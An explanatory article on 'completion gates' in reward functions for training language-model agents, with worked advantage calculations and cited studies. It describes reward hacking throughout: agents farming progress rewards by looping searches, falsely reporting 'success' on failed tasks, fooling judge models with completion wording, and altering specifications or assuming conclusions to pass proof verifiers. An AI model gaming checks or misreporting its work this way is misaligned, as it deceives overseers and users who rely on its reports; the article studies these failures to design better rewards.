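# Completion gates in reward functions: giving unfinished attempts no positive reward when training language-model agents

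## Rollouts, rewards and the problem of unfinished attempts

A completion gate is a yes-or-no factor in a reward function, the rule that scores a language-model agent's work during training. A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading the results. Developers improve these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times, a program scores each try, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. With a completion gate, a try that ends before the task is done gets no positive reward, however much the agent achieved.

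In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent to fix bugs in software repositories, starting from a small open model with three billion parameters. The agent had a budget of 15 turns to fix a bug and submit a patch, the file of changes that should repair it. A turn is one model output, such as a shell command, together with the response it gets. The agent had a shell for running commands, a file editor, web search, and a Submit tool that generates the patch and permanently closes the working environment. A rollout, or attempt, is the complete record of one try, from the bug report to wherever the try ends.

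### The training loop

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe training as a repeated loop of generating, evaluating and updating in their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. For the coding agent, the loop begins when the training system gives the model the same bug report several times, often eight. The attempts differ because the model's outputs involve chance. One may open the right file at once while another searches the wrong directory for ten turns. A test script then runs on each submitted patch, and the reward function turns the result into a number. The algorithm then updates the model, and the updated model produces the next batch of attempts.

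Generating attempts takes up much of the time in a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90%, and their own measurements, on shorter responses, ranged from 49% to 58%. A few very long attempts can hold up a whole batch, which is one practical reason for having a budget.

Why try the same bug eight times? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that the repeats allow a comparison. If all eight attempts fail, there is no success to imitate, and if all eight succeed, there is no failure to move away from. Training learns from the mixed groups. The usual way to make the comparison is the group-relative advantage, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems as part of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For attempt i in a group,

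A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is the attempt's reward, μ is the average reward of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt's behaviour more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If one of four attempts at the bug passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

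Advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. Adding 5 to all four rewards would leave every advantage unchanged. A reward of zero is therefore a penalty in this group, because the average is higher. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update, even though its attempts took as much computing time as any others. Some methods do not divide by σ, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

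In the usual form of the method, every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote during an attempt receives the same advantage. When that advantage is positive, training reinforces the attempt's wasted searches along with its good edits.

### How an attempt can end

When the coding agent calls Submit, its attempt is solved if the patch passes the tests and finished but wrong if the patch fails. In both cases, there is a final patch that the test script can evaluate.

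The agent can also stop without finishing. It might write a closing message announcing that the bug is fixed without having submitted a patch. Whether such a message ends the attempt depends on the surrounding software. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on mixed tasks in four environments, and in one of them any text-only reply closes the session. An explicit stop signal doesn't guarantee completion either. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a telecom support task that required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The model called a function named "done" when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the run ended.

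The remaining way an attempt can end is truncation, when the budget runs out or the training system cuts the attempt off. The coding agent may still be reading files when its fifteenth turn runs out. Zhang and colleagues count time limits, step limits and exhausted context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) as budget endings. They separate these from infrastructure failures, such as an environment that never starts, which have nothing to do with the agent's ability. In three of its four environments, their system could also cut attempts off early. Once 80% of a group's attempts had finished, it terminated any remaining attempt that had been running for 2,400 seconds, instead of the usual 3,600. Two equally slow attempts could therefore end differently, depending on how fast the rest of their groups were.

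Truncation can reflect a tight budget as much as a weak agent. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on real programming tasks under different limits. With 10 tool calls and 3,000 tokens, the success rate was 3% both before and after training. With 40 calls and 6,000 tokens, it rose from 4% to 22%. Because both limits changed together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of calls from that of text length, but a tight budget can clearly cut off work that would have succeeded.

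In the literature on training systems, a "partial rollout" is often a generation that the system pauses and resumes later to save computing time, rather than an attempt that ends unfinished. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *APRIL*, start 512 attempts when they need 256, stop the rest as soon as the first 256 are complete, and store the interrupted ones for the next round. This raised the rate of text generation by up to 44%. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes a similar buffer, from which the system deletes attempts that have waited too many rounds. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) adds a correction because an older version of the model wrote the first part of a resumed attempt.

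A completion gate applies to attempts that never reach completion. A paused attempt of this sort has not ended, so the gate does not apply to it yet. A training system that uses both techniques has to wait until the resumed attempt ends before scoring it; otherwise it would penalize the agent because the scheduler paused the attempt. Some systems avoid the issue by never resuming attempts. Zhang and colleagues discard any attempts still running each time they load new weights into the model that generates them.

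### Why unfinished attempts are hard to score

Unfinished attempts are hard to score because the final result is missing. If the coding agent never submits, there is no patch to test. Even more is missing when the score depends on a whole conversation. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools safely and scored them against a checklist covering the choice of tools, their inputs, the final response and its helpfulness. They considered attempts cut off by the token limit too incomplete for the checklist to be reliable. An agent that has done nothing unsafe by the cutoff may not have reached the point where it would.

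A truncated coding attempt may still have left a correct repair in the repository, lacking only the call to Submit. In their coding and terminal environments, Zhang and colleagues therefore test the work as it stands when the budget runs out and give 80% of the reward it would otherwise earn. They give truncated attempts no reward in their office-assistant environment, where tasks are short and an overrun may mean that the agent was repeating itself.

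Rewarding intermediate steps creates a less obvious problem. Developers add these progress rewards because a weak agent may almost never fix a bug, and it learns very little from a reward that is nearly always zero. Sun and colleagues gave 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, 0.1 if the tool ran without error, and 0.2 for choosing the shell, the editor or Submit. A single valid shell command could therefore receive 0.4. Passing the tests scored 10, submitting a failing patch scored 0, and never submitting scored −2.

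If the rewards are simply added together, an agent can earn more by never submitting than by submitting a failed repair, despite the penalty of −2. An agent that runs 15 valid search commands and never submits collects 15 × 0.4 = 6 in progress rewards, which the penalty reduces to +4. An agent that makes a genuine but unsuccessful repair and submits it on turn 5 collects 5 × 0.4 = 2, for a total of +2. When Sun and colleagues added the rewards this way, their agent learned to repeat the search command "grep" until it ran out of turns.

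### The general form of a completion gate

A completion gate removes that income. Let C, the completion indicator, be 1 if the attempt meets the chosen test of being finished and 0 if it does not. Let Q be the quality score that the attempt would otherwise receive, and let u, which is zero or negative, be the reward for an unfinished attempt. The gated reward is

R = C·Q + (1 − C)·u

One of the two terms is always zero, so an attempt receives Q when C = 1 and u when C = 0, regardless of what Q would have been.

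A group of four failed attempts at the bug, scored with the reward values above, shows the effect. Two attempts search for 15 turns and never submit, and the other two submit wrong patches, one on turn 5 and one on turn 8. In the gated version, C is 1 if the agent called Submit and u is still −2, so the only change is that unsubmitted attempts lose their progress rewards.

| Attempt | Reward, no gate | Advantage, no gate | Reward, gated | Advantage, gated |
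|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 searches, no submission | 4.0 | +0.86 | −2.0 | −0.98 |
| 15 searches, no submission | 4.0 | +0.86 | −2.0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong patch on turn 5 | 2.0 | −1.59 | 2.0 | +0.73 |
| Wrong patch on turn 8 | 3.2 | −0.12 | 3.2 | +1.24 |

Without the gate, training reinforces the endless searching and discourages both submissions. Adding the gate flips all four signs, so training reinforces submitting. No attempt in this group fixed the bug, so the agent learns from the gated version to finish attempts but not to solve the task.

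Loye and colleagues used this formula in one of the baselines they compared with their checklist. A separate safety model judged each completed attempt and returned +1 or −1 as Q. C was 1 if the agent's output reached its natural stopping point within the token limit, and u was −0.5. The agent therefore received +1 for finishing safely, −1 for finishing unsafely and −0.5 for not finishing. An unfinished attempt can never earn positive reward under this rule, but it still scores higher than an unsafe finished one. A gate guarantees that finishing earns a higher reward than not finishing only if Q is always greater than u.

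The designer of a gate must decide what sets C. If the coding agent ends with a confident message and no patch, then C = 1 under the rule "the agent stopped of its own accord" and C = 0 under the rule "the agent called Submit". The second rule still gives C = 1 if the agent calls Submit without changing the repository. Published gates differ in what they test, and some require much more than finishing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends multiplying step rewards by whether the task succeeded. In its example, an agent fills in a form and reaches the review page but never submits, so it earns nothing for those steps.

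The value of u is a separate choice, and it can be zero or a penalty. Because advantages are relative, its effect depends on what the other attempts in the group received. If all attempts in the group are unfinished and receive the same u, the model learns nothing from them. Instead of choosing a value, a developer can leave unfinished attempts out of the update, which practitioners call masking.

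Whether a gate has any effect depends on what Q rewards. If Q is 1 for a submitted patch that passes the tests and 0 for everything else, an attempt without a submission already scores 0, so a gate with u = 0 changes no rewards. The gate matters once Q includes something an agent can earn without finishing, such as progress rewards, credit for partly working code, or marks for good conduct. Q also determines what the agent learns from the attempts that pass the gate. In the table, the wrong patch on turn 8 gets the highest gated advantage, ahead of the equally wrong patch on turn 5, because three more turns of valid commands earned it another 1.2.

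## Choosing what counts as finished

The test that sets C determines what an agent must do to receive any positive reward. Published reward functions use five main kinds of test, which the table orders from easiest to hardest to pass without doing the work.

| Test for C = 1 | What sets it | Cheapest way to pass | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output ends with an end-of-sequence token | The model, by producing the token | Stop at once | Ending within the budget |
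| A program can parse a final answer | The model writes the answer and a parser reads it | Write any answer in the right format | Answering in the right format |
| The agent calls a submit tool | The agent, by making the call | Submit without changing anything | Submitting before the budget runs out |
| A judge model finds the work complete | A second language model that reads the record | Produce a record that looks complete | Completing the work, or appearing to |
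| The environment is in the required state | A test script or a database comparison | Reach that state by a shortcut the check misses | Producing the result that the check covers |

### An end-of-sequence token

A language model marks the end of its output with a special end-of-sequence token. If the budget runs out first, the token is missing, so a program can detect truncation by checking the last token. This test takes little compute and is almost never wrong about truncation, but a model can pass it after writing a single word.

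Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, based a gate on this test. They wanted agents to use tools for ordinary requests but resist harmful requests from users and hostile instructions hidden in tool output. They used a large DeepSeek model to write 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool messages for training, then filtered and spot-checked them. The agent worked in a sandbox that ran its tool calls and returned the results. When the agent asked the user for permission, the sandbox answered yes or no at random.

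The reward is a product:

R = EOS × THINK × R_scenario

EOS is 1 if the output ends with the end-of-sequence token. THINK is 1 if every opening reasoning tag has a matching closing tag. R_scenario is 1 if the agent behaves correctly for the kind of request it receives. In the general formula, C = EOS × THINK, Q = R_scenario and u = 0.

| Situation | What earns R_scenario = 1 |
|---|---|
| Benign request | At least one tool call, every call in valid format with a name and arguments, and no request for permission |
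| Harmful request | No tool call, and a response that a classifier recognises as a refusal |
| Legitimate request for a risky action | Asking permission, then acting if the answer is yes and refraining if it is no |
| Malicious output from a tool | Alerting the user through a permission request, then following the answer in the same way |

Sha and colleagues first rewarded the model whenever its response to a harmful request contained no tagged tool calls. They added the refusal classifier after finding that the model could still try to call tools without using the tags.

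This gate changes the reward for an agent that makes one valid tool call and then rambles until its budget runs out. The agent has already met the condition for a benign request, so only the EOS factor removes the reward. But an agent can still earn the full reward by calling any tool in the correct format and stopping, because the benign rule doesn't test whether the call helped. As defined, the THINK factor also passes outputs with no reasoning tags. In their own reward, Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, because a model might drop its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety rules.

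Sha and colleagues used models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters and normalized rewards across the whole batch. They trained one version of each model on user threats only and another on both user and tool threats. The table compares the second version with the untrained model.

| Test | 7B untrained | 7B trained | 14B untrained | 14B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, own test | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
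| Sensitive requests, own test | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| Malicious tools, own test | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 94.6 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary tasks, own test | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
| Berkeley function calling | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| Berkeley function calling, live | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

The largest gains are on the researchers' own tests, which resemble the training data, and the results on public benchmarks are weaker. The 14B model lost 28 points on the Berkeley function-calling test, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the training preserves or even improves performance on benign tasks. Training on user threats alone also made the 14B model more vulnerable to attacks through tools, raising its InjecAgent score from 12.4 to 51.4.

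These numbers do not measure the effect of the gate. Sha and colleagues trained every model with both structural checks. They ran no version that dropped a check or added the terms instead of multiplying them, so the scenario rewards could account for all of the improvement. They also do not report how many attempts finished before and after training.

Loye and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from training three newer models with an adapted version of this reward. On Qwen3-8B, the training cut the average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 24.2%, while function-calling accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.8%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, function-calling accuracy fell to zero, and two further runs with different random seeds also failed. They attribute these failures to the reward being too coarse to distinguish a well-grounded refusal from an empty or incomplete response.

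The gate is unlikely to be the sole cause of that collapse. The baseline that used a safety model as its judge collapsed on GLM-4.7-Flash too, while the checklist reward raised function-calling accuracy from 68.4% to 71.0%. Both rewards used the same gate, with u = −0.5, and differed mainly in Q.

### A final answer or a submit call

A gate that requires a parseable answer is slightly stricter than one that requires only a stop token, because the agent has to produce an answer in a particular form. A gate that requires a submit call makes the agent submit its work explicitly. An attempt can pass either gate even if the answer or submitted work is bad.

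Such a signal can be unreliable, as it is in AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks involving email, shopping and payments. Agents there end a task by sending a supervisor a message with a status of "success" or "fail". In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared these messages with the benchmark's own checks. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they ended a task, even if they had failed. The other two sometimes admitted failure, but they claimed success in 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed attempts with a status message.

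A gate that checked for a status message would count all of these failures as finished. A gate that required the word "success" would be worse, because it would withhold reward from the 454 honest reports of failure and accept the false claims of success.

How much this matters depends on Q. If the gate is based on the submit call, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, an agent can pass it with an empty patch, but it earns nothing if Q consists only of the test result. If Q also contains progress rewards, the agent keeps any it collected before submitting. A submit call is therefore a reasonable test of completion when something else checks the work. Unlike a stop token, it also leaves a definite product to check.

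### A judge model's verdict

Many tasks have no test script. For these, a second language model, called a judge model, can read the record of an attempt and estimate whether the agent did everything the task required.

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, used such a judge to train a planner. The planner chooses which searches and calculations to run, and a separate, untrained model writes the answer. The judge returns 1 if the planner's tool calls are complete and 0 if a necessary call is missing. The training system averages N verdicts:

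R_comp = (1/N) · Σ γ_i(τ)

Here τ is the attempt and γ_i(τ) is the i-th verdict. An attempt in an invalid format receives −1. Any other attempt receives R_comp, minus penalties for repeated calls and tool errors. The format check is therefore the only gate. Completeness is a graded score, so an attempt with half its verdicts favorable receives 0.5 before penalties.

Li and colleagues argue that completeness is easier to judge than correctness. In one of their examples, an agent had to find the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. It looked up Beijing's weather, invented the figures for Shanghai and reported a difference. A judge that assessed the final answer accepted it, but one that assessed the tool calls rejected the attempt because the agent had not searched for Shanghai's weather.

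On 925 attempts with human labels, the completeness verdict matched the label 74.59% of the time, compared with 65.30% for the verdict on the answer. The completeness verdict was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and the judge used in training may have been less accurate because it had only 30 billion parameters, while the model tested here had 235 billion.

The trained 8B planner reached 82.7% completeness on ordinary questions, against 69.6% for an agent trained on final answers. Since that measure is close to the training reward, the questions with known answers are a better test. On those, the planner's system scored 51.6% and the other agent 45.2%. The easiest way to score well with this judge is to make extra calls that look relevant, and the number of calls grew under two of the three training algorithms. The gain on known answers suggests that at least some of those calls were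 useful.

### What a judge's mistakes are worth

Suppose a judge sets C, an attempt that passes receives 1, and an attempt that does not pass receives u. An agent can fake completion by doing little or no work and writing a confident closing message. The judge accepts a fraction f of these fakes and a fraction t of the attempts that really are complete. An honest agent completes the task with probability p, and otherwise admits that it has not finished and receives u. The average rewards are

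faking: f + (1 − f)·u

honest work: p·t + (1 − p·t)·u

Suppose u = 0 and the judge passes 10% of fakes and every complete attempt. Faking then earns 0.1 per attempt, and honest work earns p. Honest work earns five times as much as faking on a task that the agent can complete half the time, but only half as much on a task that it completes 5% of the time. In general, honest work earns more only if p is greater than f/t.

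A penalty for unfinished attempts does not change this threshold, because both strategies risk the same penalty. With u = −0.5, faking still earns more than honest work on the 5% task (−0.35 versus −0.425) because it passes more often.

The calculation assumes that an honest unfinished attempt never passes. If the judge accepted honest unfinished attempts as often as fakes, honest work would earn more reward than faking whenever t exceeded f, because the agent would sometimes complete the task and would otherwise pass as often as if it had faked. Faking earns more reward only if falsely claiming completion makes an unfinished attempt more likely to pass.

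Advani found that, in simulated customer-service conversations, model judges scored attempts 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when they used the vocabulary of completion, whatever the real outcome. The judges were also poor at separating false claims from real successes. Even with the full task specification, none exceeded 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

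Published error rates suggest where the threshold might lie. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared their own judge, the Universal Verifier, with two earlier ones on web tasks. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested a judge on altered end states. The judge accepted 12% of those that narrowly missed the goal and 94% of those that differed only in harmless ways. The table uses 94% for t in the *AgentSynth* row and assumes t = 1 in the others.

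| Judge | Failures accepted (f) | Faking pays if the agent completes fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 10% of attempts |
| Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier | 1–8% | 1–8% |
| *AgentSynth* | 12% | 13% |
| WebJudge | at least 22% | at least 22% |
| WebVoyager | at least 45% | at least 45% |

These rates come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. They also describe failures in general, while training can produce failures that the judge is especially likely to accept. In a group of eight fakes, a judge with f = 10% has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that fake gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If the judge accepted the fake because of a particular phrase, training makes that phrase more common and f rises. At f = 40%, faking has a higher expected reward than a real attempt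 on any task that the agent completes less than 40% of the time.

An overly strict judge also does damage, because lowering t raises f/t. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judging methods on 931 attempts at phone tasks and found both kinds of error. In the hardest cases, one underlying model tended to reject real successes and another tended to accept failures. The best combination of method and model was 90.9% accurate. When the researchers trained agents with several of the judges, more accurate judges produced better agents, though they tested this in only one training environment.

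A judge's mistakes do less harm when it sets only C and something else determines Q. If a test script scores the result, a fake that passes the gate earns nothing. Progress rewards bring back some of the risk. The coding agent that searches for 15 turns gets 6 in progress rewards if a judge wrongly passes it and −2 otherwise. At f = 10%, it averages −1.2, compared with +2 for submitting a failed repair on turn 5, and the two strategies would earn the same at f = 50%.

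### A check on the environment

A hard-coded check that inspects the environment doesn't read the agent's closing message, so it can't be misled by it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such a check with a language-model judge on 120 computer tasks, using the same checklist for both. The hard-coded check agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the judge agreed with it on 95. Much of the gap arose because the check read the exact state of the application, while the judge had to infer it from partial evidence, such as a narrow view of a terminal.

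Environment checks can still miss procedural violations. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on a customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes involved a violation, such as skipping a required policy check. Training on that comparison alone would reinforce the violations along with the correct results.

In *Klear-AgentForge*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an environment check to train an 8B model on tool-use and coding tasks. An attempt receives 1 if its format is correct and it completes the task, and 0 otherwise. Depending on the task, the environment checks completion by a database comparison or by the pass rate on a set of tests, so finishing a task means solving it. When C requires success and Q is constant, the gated reward is a pass-or-fail reward, and the agent learns nothing separate about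 finishing.

Few attempts receive a positive reward under this gate, so *Klear-AgentForge* adds a second kind of training for prompts where the correct sequence of tool calls is known. The model receives a reward of 1 for a single call if the call's name and all its arguments exactly match the known answer. The gate does not apply to this reward, which does not depend on finishing the task. Attempts that reach the context, step or time limit are masked, so the zero reward applies mainly to attempts that ended on their own.

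The model already performed well after imitation training on recorded examples. Reinforcement learning raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, from 38.2% to 40.4%. After the developers merged the coding model with a separately trained tool-use model, the score was 39.4%. On airline customer service, the merged model scored 41.5%, up from 32.0% before reinforcement learning. The developers did not compare these results with those from a weaker completion test. In the bug-fixing runs, the training reward jumped after about 40 steps, just as performance on validation tasks began to fall. A strict check on the training tasks therefore did not guarantee progress on new ones.

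### Finishing as a bonus

A completion indicator can also add reward without controlling the rest of it. *CrossEnv* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks that span several software environments, uses

R = 0.85·ΔP − 0.20·ΔV − n/100 + I_F·(0.10 + 0.05·I_D·e)

From the start of an attempt to its end, the weighted share of task checks passed rises by ΔP, and the weighted share of constraints violated rises by ΔV. The number of invalid actions is n. I_F is 1 only if every check passes and the final answer is valid. I_D indicates whether the agent followed the rules for discovering tools, and e, between 0 and 1, is higher when the agent needs fewer turns.

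Suppose an agent starts with no checks passed, breaks no constraints and takes no invalid actions. If it satisfies 80% of the checks and stops, it earns 0.68. Completing the rest brings the total to between 0.95 and 1. Most of the reward is therefore available without finishing, but an agent cannot earn the small speed bonus by giving up early, because that bonus is multiplied by I_F.

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, used a finishing bonus to train an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among several copies of an agent working in parallel. Training changed only the orchestrator and left these subagents fixed. The reward was

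R = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel rewards the creation of subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which subagents complete their assigned subtasks.

The developers included the first bonus, r_parallel, because orchestrators tended to fall back on doing everything with a single agent. But an orchestrator could earn this bonus by launching many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The developers added r_finish to discourage this. Because r_finish is a separate term added to the total, an orchestrator that launches twenty subagents, none of which finishes, still keeps λ₁·r_parallel. Multiplying r_parallel by r_finish would have removed that reward. An orchestrator can also raise its finishing rate by handing out subtasks so trivial that they are bound to succeed.

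The Kimi Team reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. Kimi's announcement of the model says this encouraged parallel work early on and gradually shifted the focus to task success. An orchestrator could earn reward from trivial subtasks at the beginning, but by the end only r_perf counted. On broad search tasks, the parallel system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. The comparison is between two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of r_finish.

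The finishing bonus also applies only to the subagents. The reward has no term for the orchestrator's decision to stop, so training shapes that decision only through the other terms. This seems to be usual for teams of agents. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed a curated collection of 84 works and found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

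## Setting the reward for an unfinished attempt

A completion gate that gives unfinished attempts a reward of zero can still encourage them, because training compares each reward with the average of its group. Zero discourages an unfinished attempt if that average is positive, but encourages it if the average is negative.

### The same zero in two groups

In this example, two tasks have eight attempts each, and the reward includes penalties that can push a finished attempt below zero. On the easier task, three attempts finish well and score 1, two finish badly and score 0.2, and three run out of budget and receive u = 0, the reward for an unfinished attempt. The average is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.452. On the harder task, five attempts finish with a score of −0.6, and three run out of budget and again receive 0. The average is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about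 0.290.

| Task | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 3 finished well | 1 | +1.27 |
| Easier | 2 finished badly | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| Easier | 3 unfinished | 0 | −0.94 |
| Harder | 5 finished with penalties | −0.6 | −0.77 |
| Harder | 3 unfinished | 0 | +1.29 |

On the harder task, training reinforces whatever the three unfinished attempts were doing when the budget ran out, such as repeating a search or writing at great length. Some attempts overrun by chance, and the update makes overrunning more likely, even if the agent has no strategy of giving up.

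Lowering u to −0.5 leaves the advantages at +1.29 and −0.77. The gap between the rewards for unfinished and finished attempts shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, from 0.290 to 0.048. At u = −0.6, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the update. At u = −0.61, the signs of the advantages reverse, and the unfinished attempts get an advantage of −1.29.

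*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the short proof behind this. If every reward R in a group becomes aR + b, with a positive, the average becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The advantage is then

(aR + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (R − μ) / σ

which is the original advantage. When a group contains only two different rewards, any change that keeps them in the same order is a change of this kind, so only the order matters.

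*ViRA* (2026), which trains agents to examine very large images, works out an extreme case in which one attempt in a group of N carries a penalty and all the others have the same reward. The penalized attempt's advantage is then −√(N − 1), whatever the size of the penalty. In a group of eight, it is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.001 or 100. A developer who adds a tiny penalty for each extra zoom can therefore get a much larger effect than intended.

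### When the size of the penalty matters

When a group has three or more different rewards, the size of u affects the advantages. On the easier task, lowering u changes them as follows.

| u | Finished well | Finished badly | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.27 | −0.50 | −0.94 |
| −0.5 | +1.17 | −0.06 | −1.13 |
| −2 | +0.99 | +0.39 | −1.26 |

The unfinished attempts' advantage falls a little further, but the advantage of attempts that finished badly changes more. It turns positive once u falls below −0.6, so training reinforces those attempts. The gap in advantage between finishing well and finishing badly also shrinks, from 1.77 to 0.60. As u falls further, every finished attempt approaches +0.77 and every unfinished one approaches −1.29. A huge penalty is therefore a poor substitute for choosing the right order, because the agent learns to finish but learns almost nothing about doing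 the task well.

Methods that do not divide by the standard deviation keep the size of the gaps between rewards. Under Dr. GRPO, one such method that Bay and Yearick describe, the unfinished attempts on the harder task would get an advantage of +0.375 at u = 0 and +0.0625 at u = −0.5. The advantage at −0.5 is one-sixth as large but still positive, so training would still push the model towards not finishing.

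Noisy scores are another reason to skip the division. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with images and text, skips it because the judge model's scores vary slightly from one reading to the next, and dividing would amplify that variation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested skipping the division on single responses. This improved results when a learned model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference on mathematics problems marked right or wrong. For a gate, the noise matters most when finished attempts score close to u, because a small error by the judge can then change which kind of attempt training reinforces.

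### A rule for choosing u

A little algebra shows when training reinforces not finishing. Let q be the share of unfinished attempts in a group and Q̄ the average score of the finished ones. The group average is

μ = q·u + (1 − q)·Q̄

and subtracting it from u gives

u − μ = (1 − q)·(u − Q̄)

Unfinished attempts therefore get a positive advantage exactly when u is higher than the average finished score. That average was 0.68 on the easier task and −0.6 on the harder one, which is below both of the values tried first.

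If u is lower than any score a finished attempt can receive, unfinished attempts cannot get a positive advantage. But some finished attempts are worse than unfinished ones, such as when an agent deletes the user's files and then reports success, which does more damage than running out of turns. So the designer should set u below the scores of finished attempts they prefer to an unfinished one, and above the scores of those they consider worse.

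In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set their rewards with an ordering like this in mind. Their agent writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification, and an automatic verifier checks the proof. The agent can cheat by changing the specification, or by adding a statement that makes the verifier assume what the agent was supposed to prove.

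| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof that succeeds only because the agent altered the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

Most submissions early in training scored near zero, so without the −1.5 penalty an agent lost nothing by not submitting, and the share of attempts with no submission rose over the first twenty training steps. This is direct evidence that u = 0 can fail in practice. Ma and colleagues describe −1.5 as below the score of any genuine attempt and above that of any dishonest one, but under their scoring an agent that alters the specification does better than one that submits nothing. The damage is limited because an honest partial proof scores at least as well as altering the specification. The agent can also submit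 several times and keep its best score, so it risks little by trying.

*RetroAgent* (2026), which plans how to make a target molecule from available chemicals, also uses −1.5, but only for attempts that never produce a well-formed tool call. It sets this penalty below the reward for a genuine search that finds no route.

### Different rewards for different endings

A designer can also use more than one value of u. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained coding agents with a limit of 100 turns. An attempt that reaches the turn limit or uses up its total token budget without fixing the bug receives 0, the same as a submitted patch that fails the tests. An attempt receives −1 if it contains a malformed tool call, if the agent submits with the wrong command, or if a single response breaks off before it is complete.

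Liu and colleagues reason that an agent that used all its turns made a real attempt, and that a further penalty would discourage exploration. When a malformed call ends an attempt on turn three, there is no way to tell whether the agent could have fixed the bug. The −1 for a broken-off response also guards against a side effect of length penalties. If a reward subtracts a little for each token, an attempt that breaks off after two turns loses almost nothing and can outscore a real attempt that failed after a hundred. Liu and colleagues used no length penalty in their main run but kept the −1, partly so that runs with and without a length penalty would differ only in that respect.

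They also skip the division by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty affects the advantages. In a group with seven attempts that ran out of turns and one malformed attempt, the average reward is −0.125. The malformed attempt gets an advantage of −0.875, and each of the seven gets +0.125. Training mildly reinforces running out of turns in this group, even though it earned zero reward and no attempt fixed the bug.

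*FrogNano* (2026), another coding agent, gets a reward of 0.5 for an attempt that solves the task but hits a limit, and zero for any failure, whether or not it finished. This is not a completion gate in the sense used here. It gives some credit for correct but unfinished attempts, but gives the agent no reason to prefer submitting a wrong solution over hitting a limit without solving the task.

Instead of lowering u, a designer can raise the lowest finished score. *Long-MDR* subtracts penalties for wasteful behaviour from the judge's score, then replaces any negative total with zero. No finished answer can then score below an unfinished attempt at zero, so the situation on the harder task cannot arise. However, a slightly wasteful wrong answer and a very wasteful one both score zero, so the reward does not favour the less wasteful one.

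### A fixed penalty in safety training

*RUBAS*, the checklist reward for safe tool use, gives every unfinished attempt a reward of −0.5. Loye and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write 2,353 training tasks and a checklist for each. Of these tasks, 2,000 were harmful requests, 235 were sensitive but legitimate, and 118 were ordinary. A separate safety model judges whether the agent refused, and programs check every other item on the checklist.
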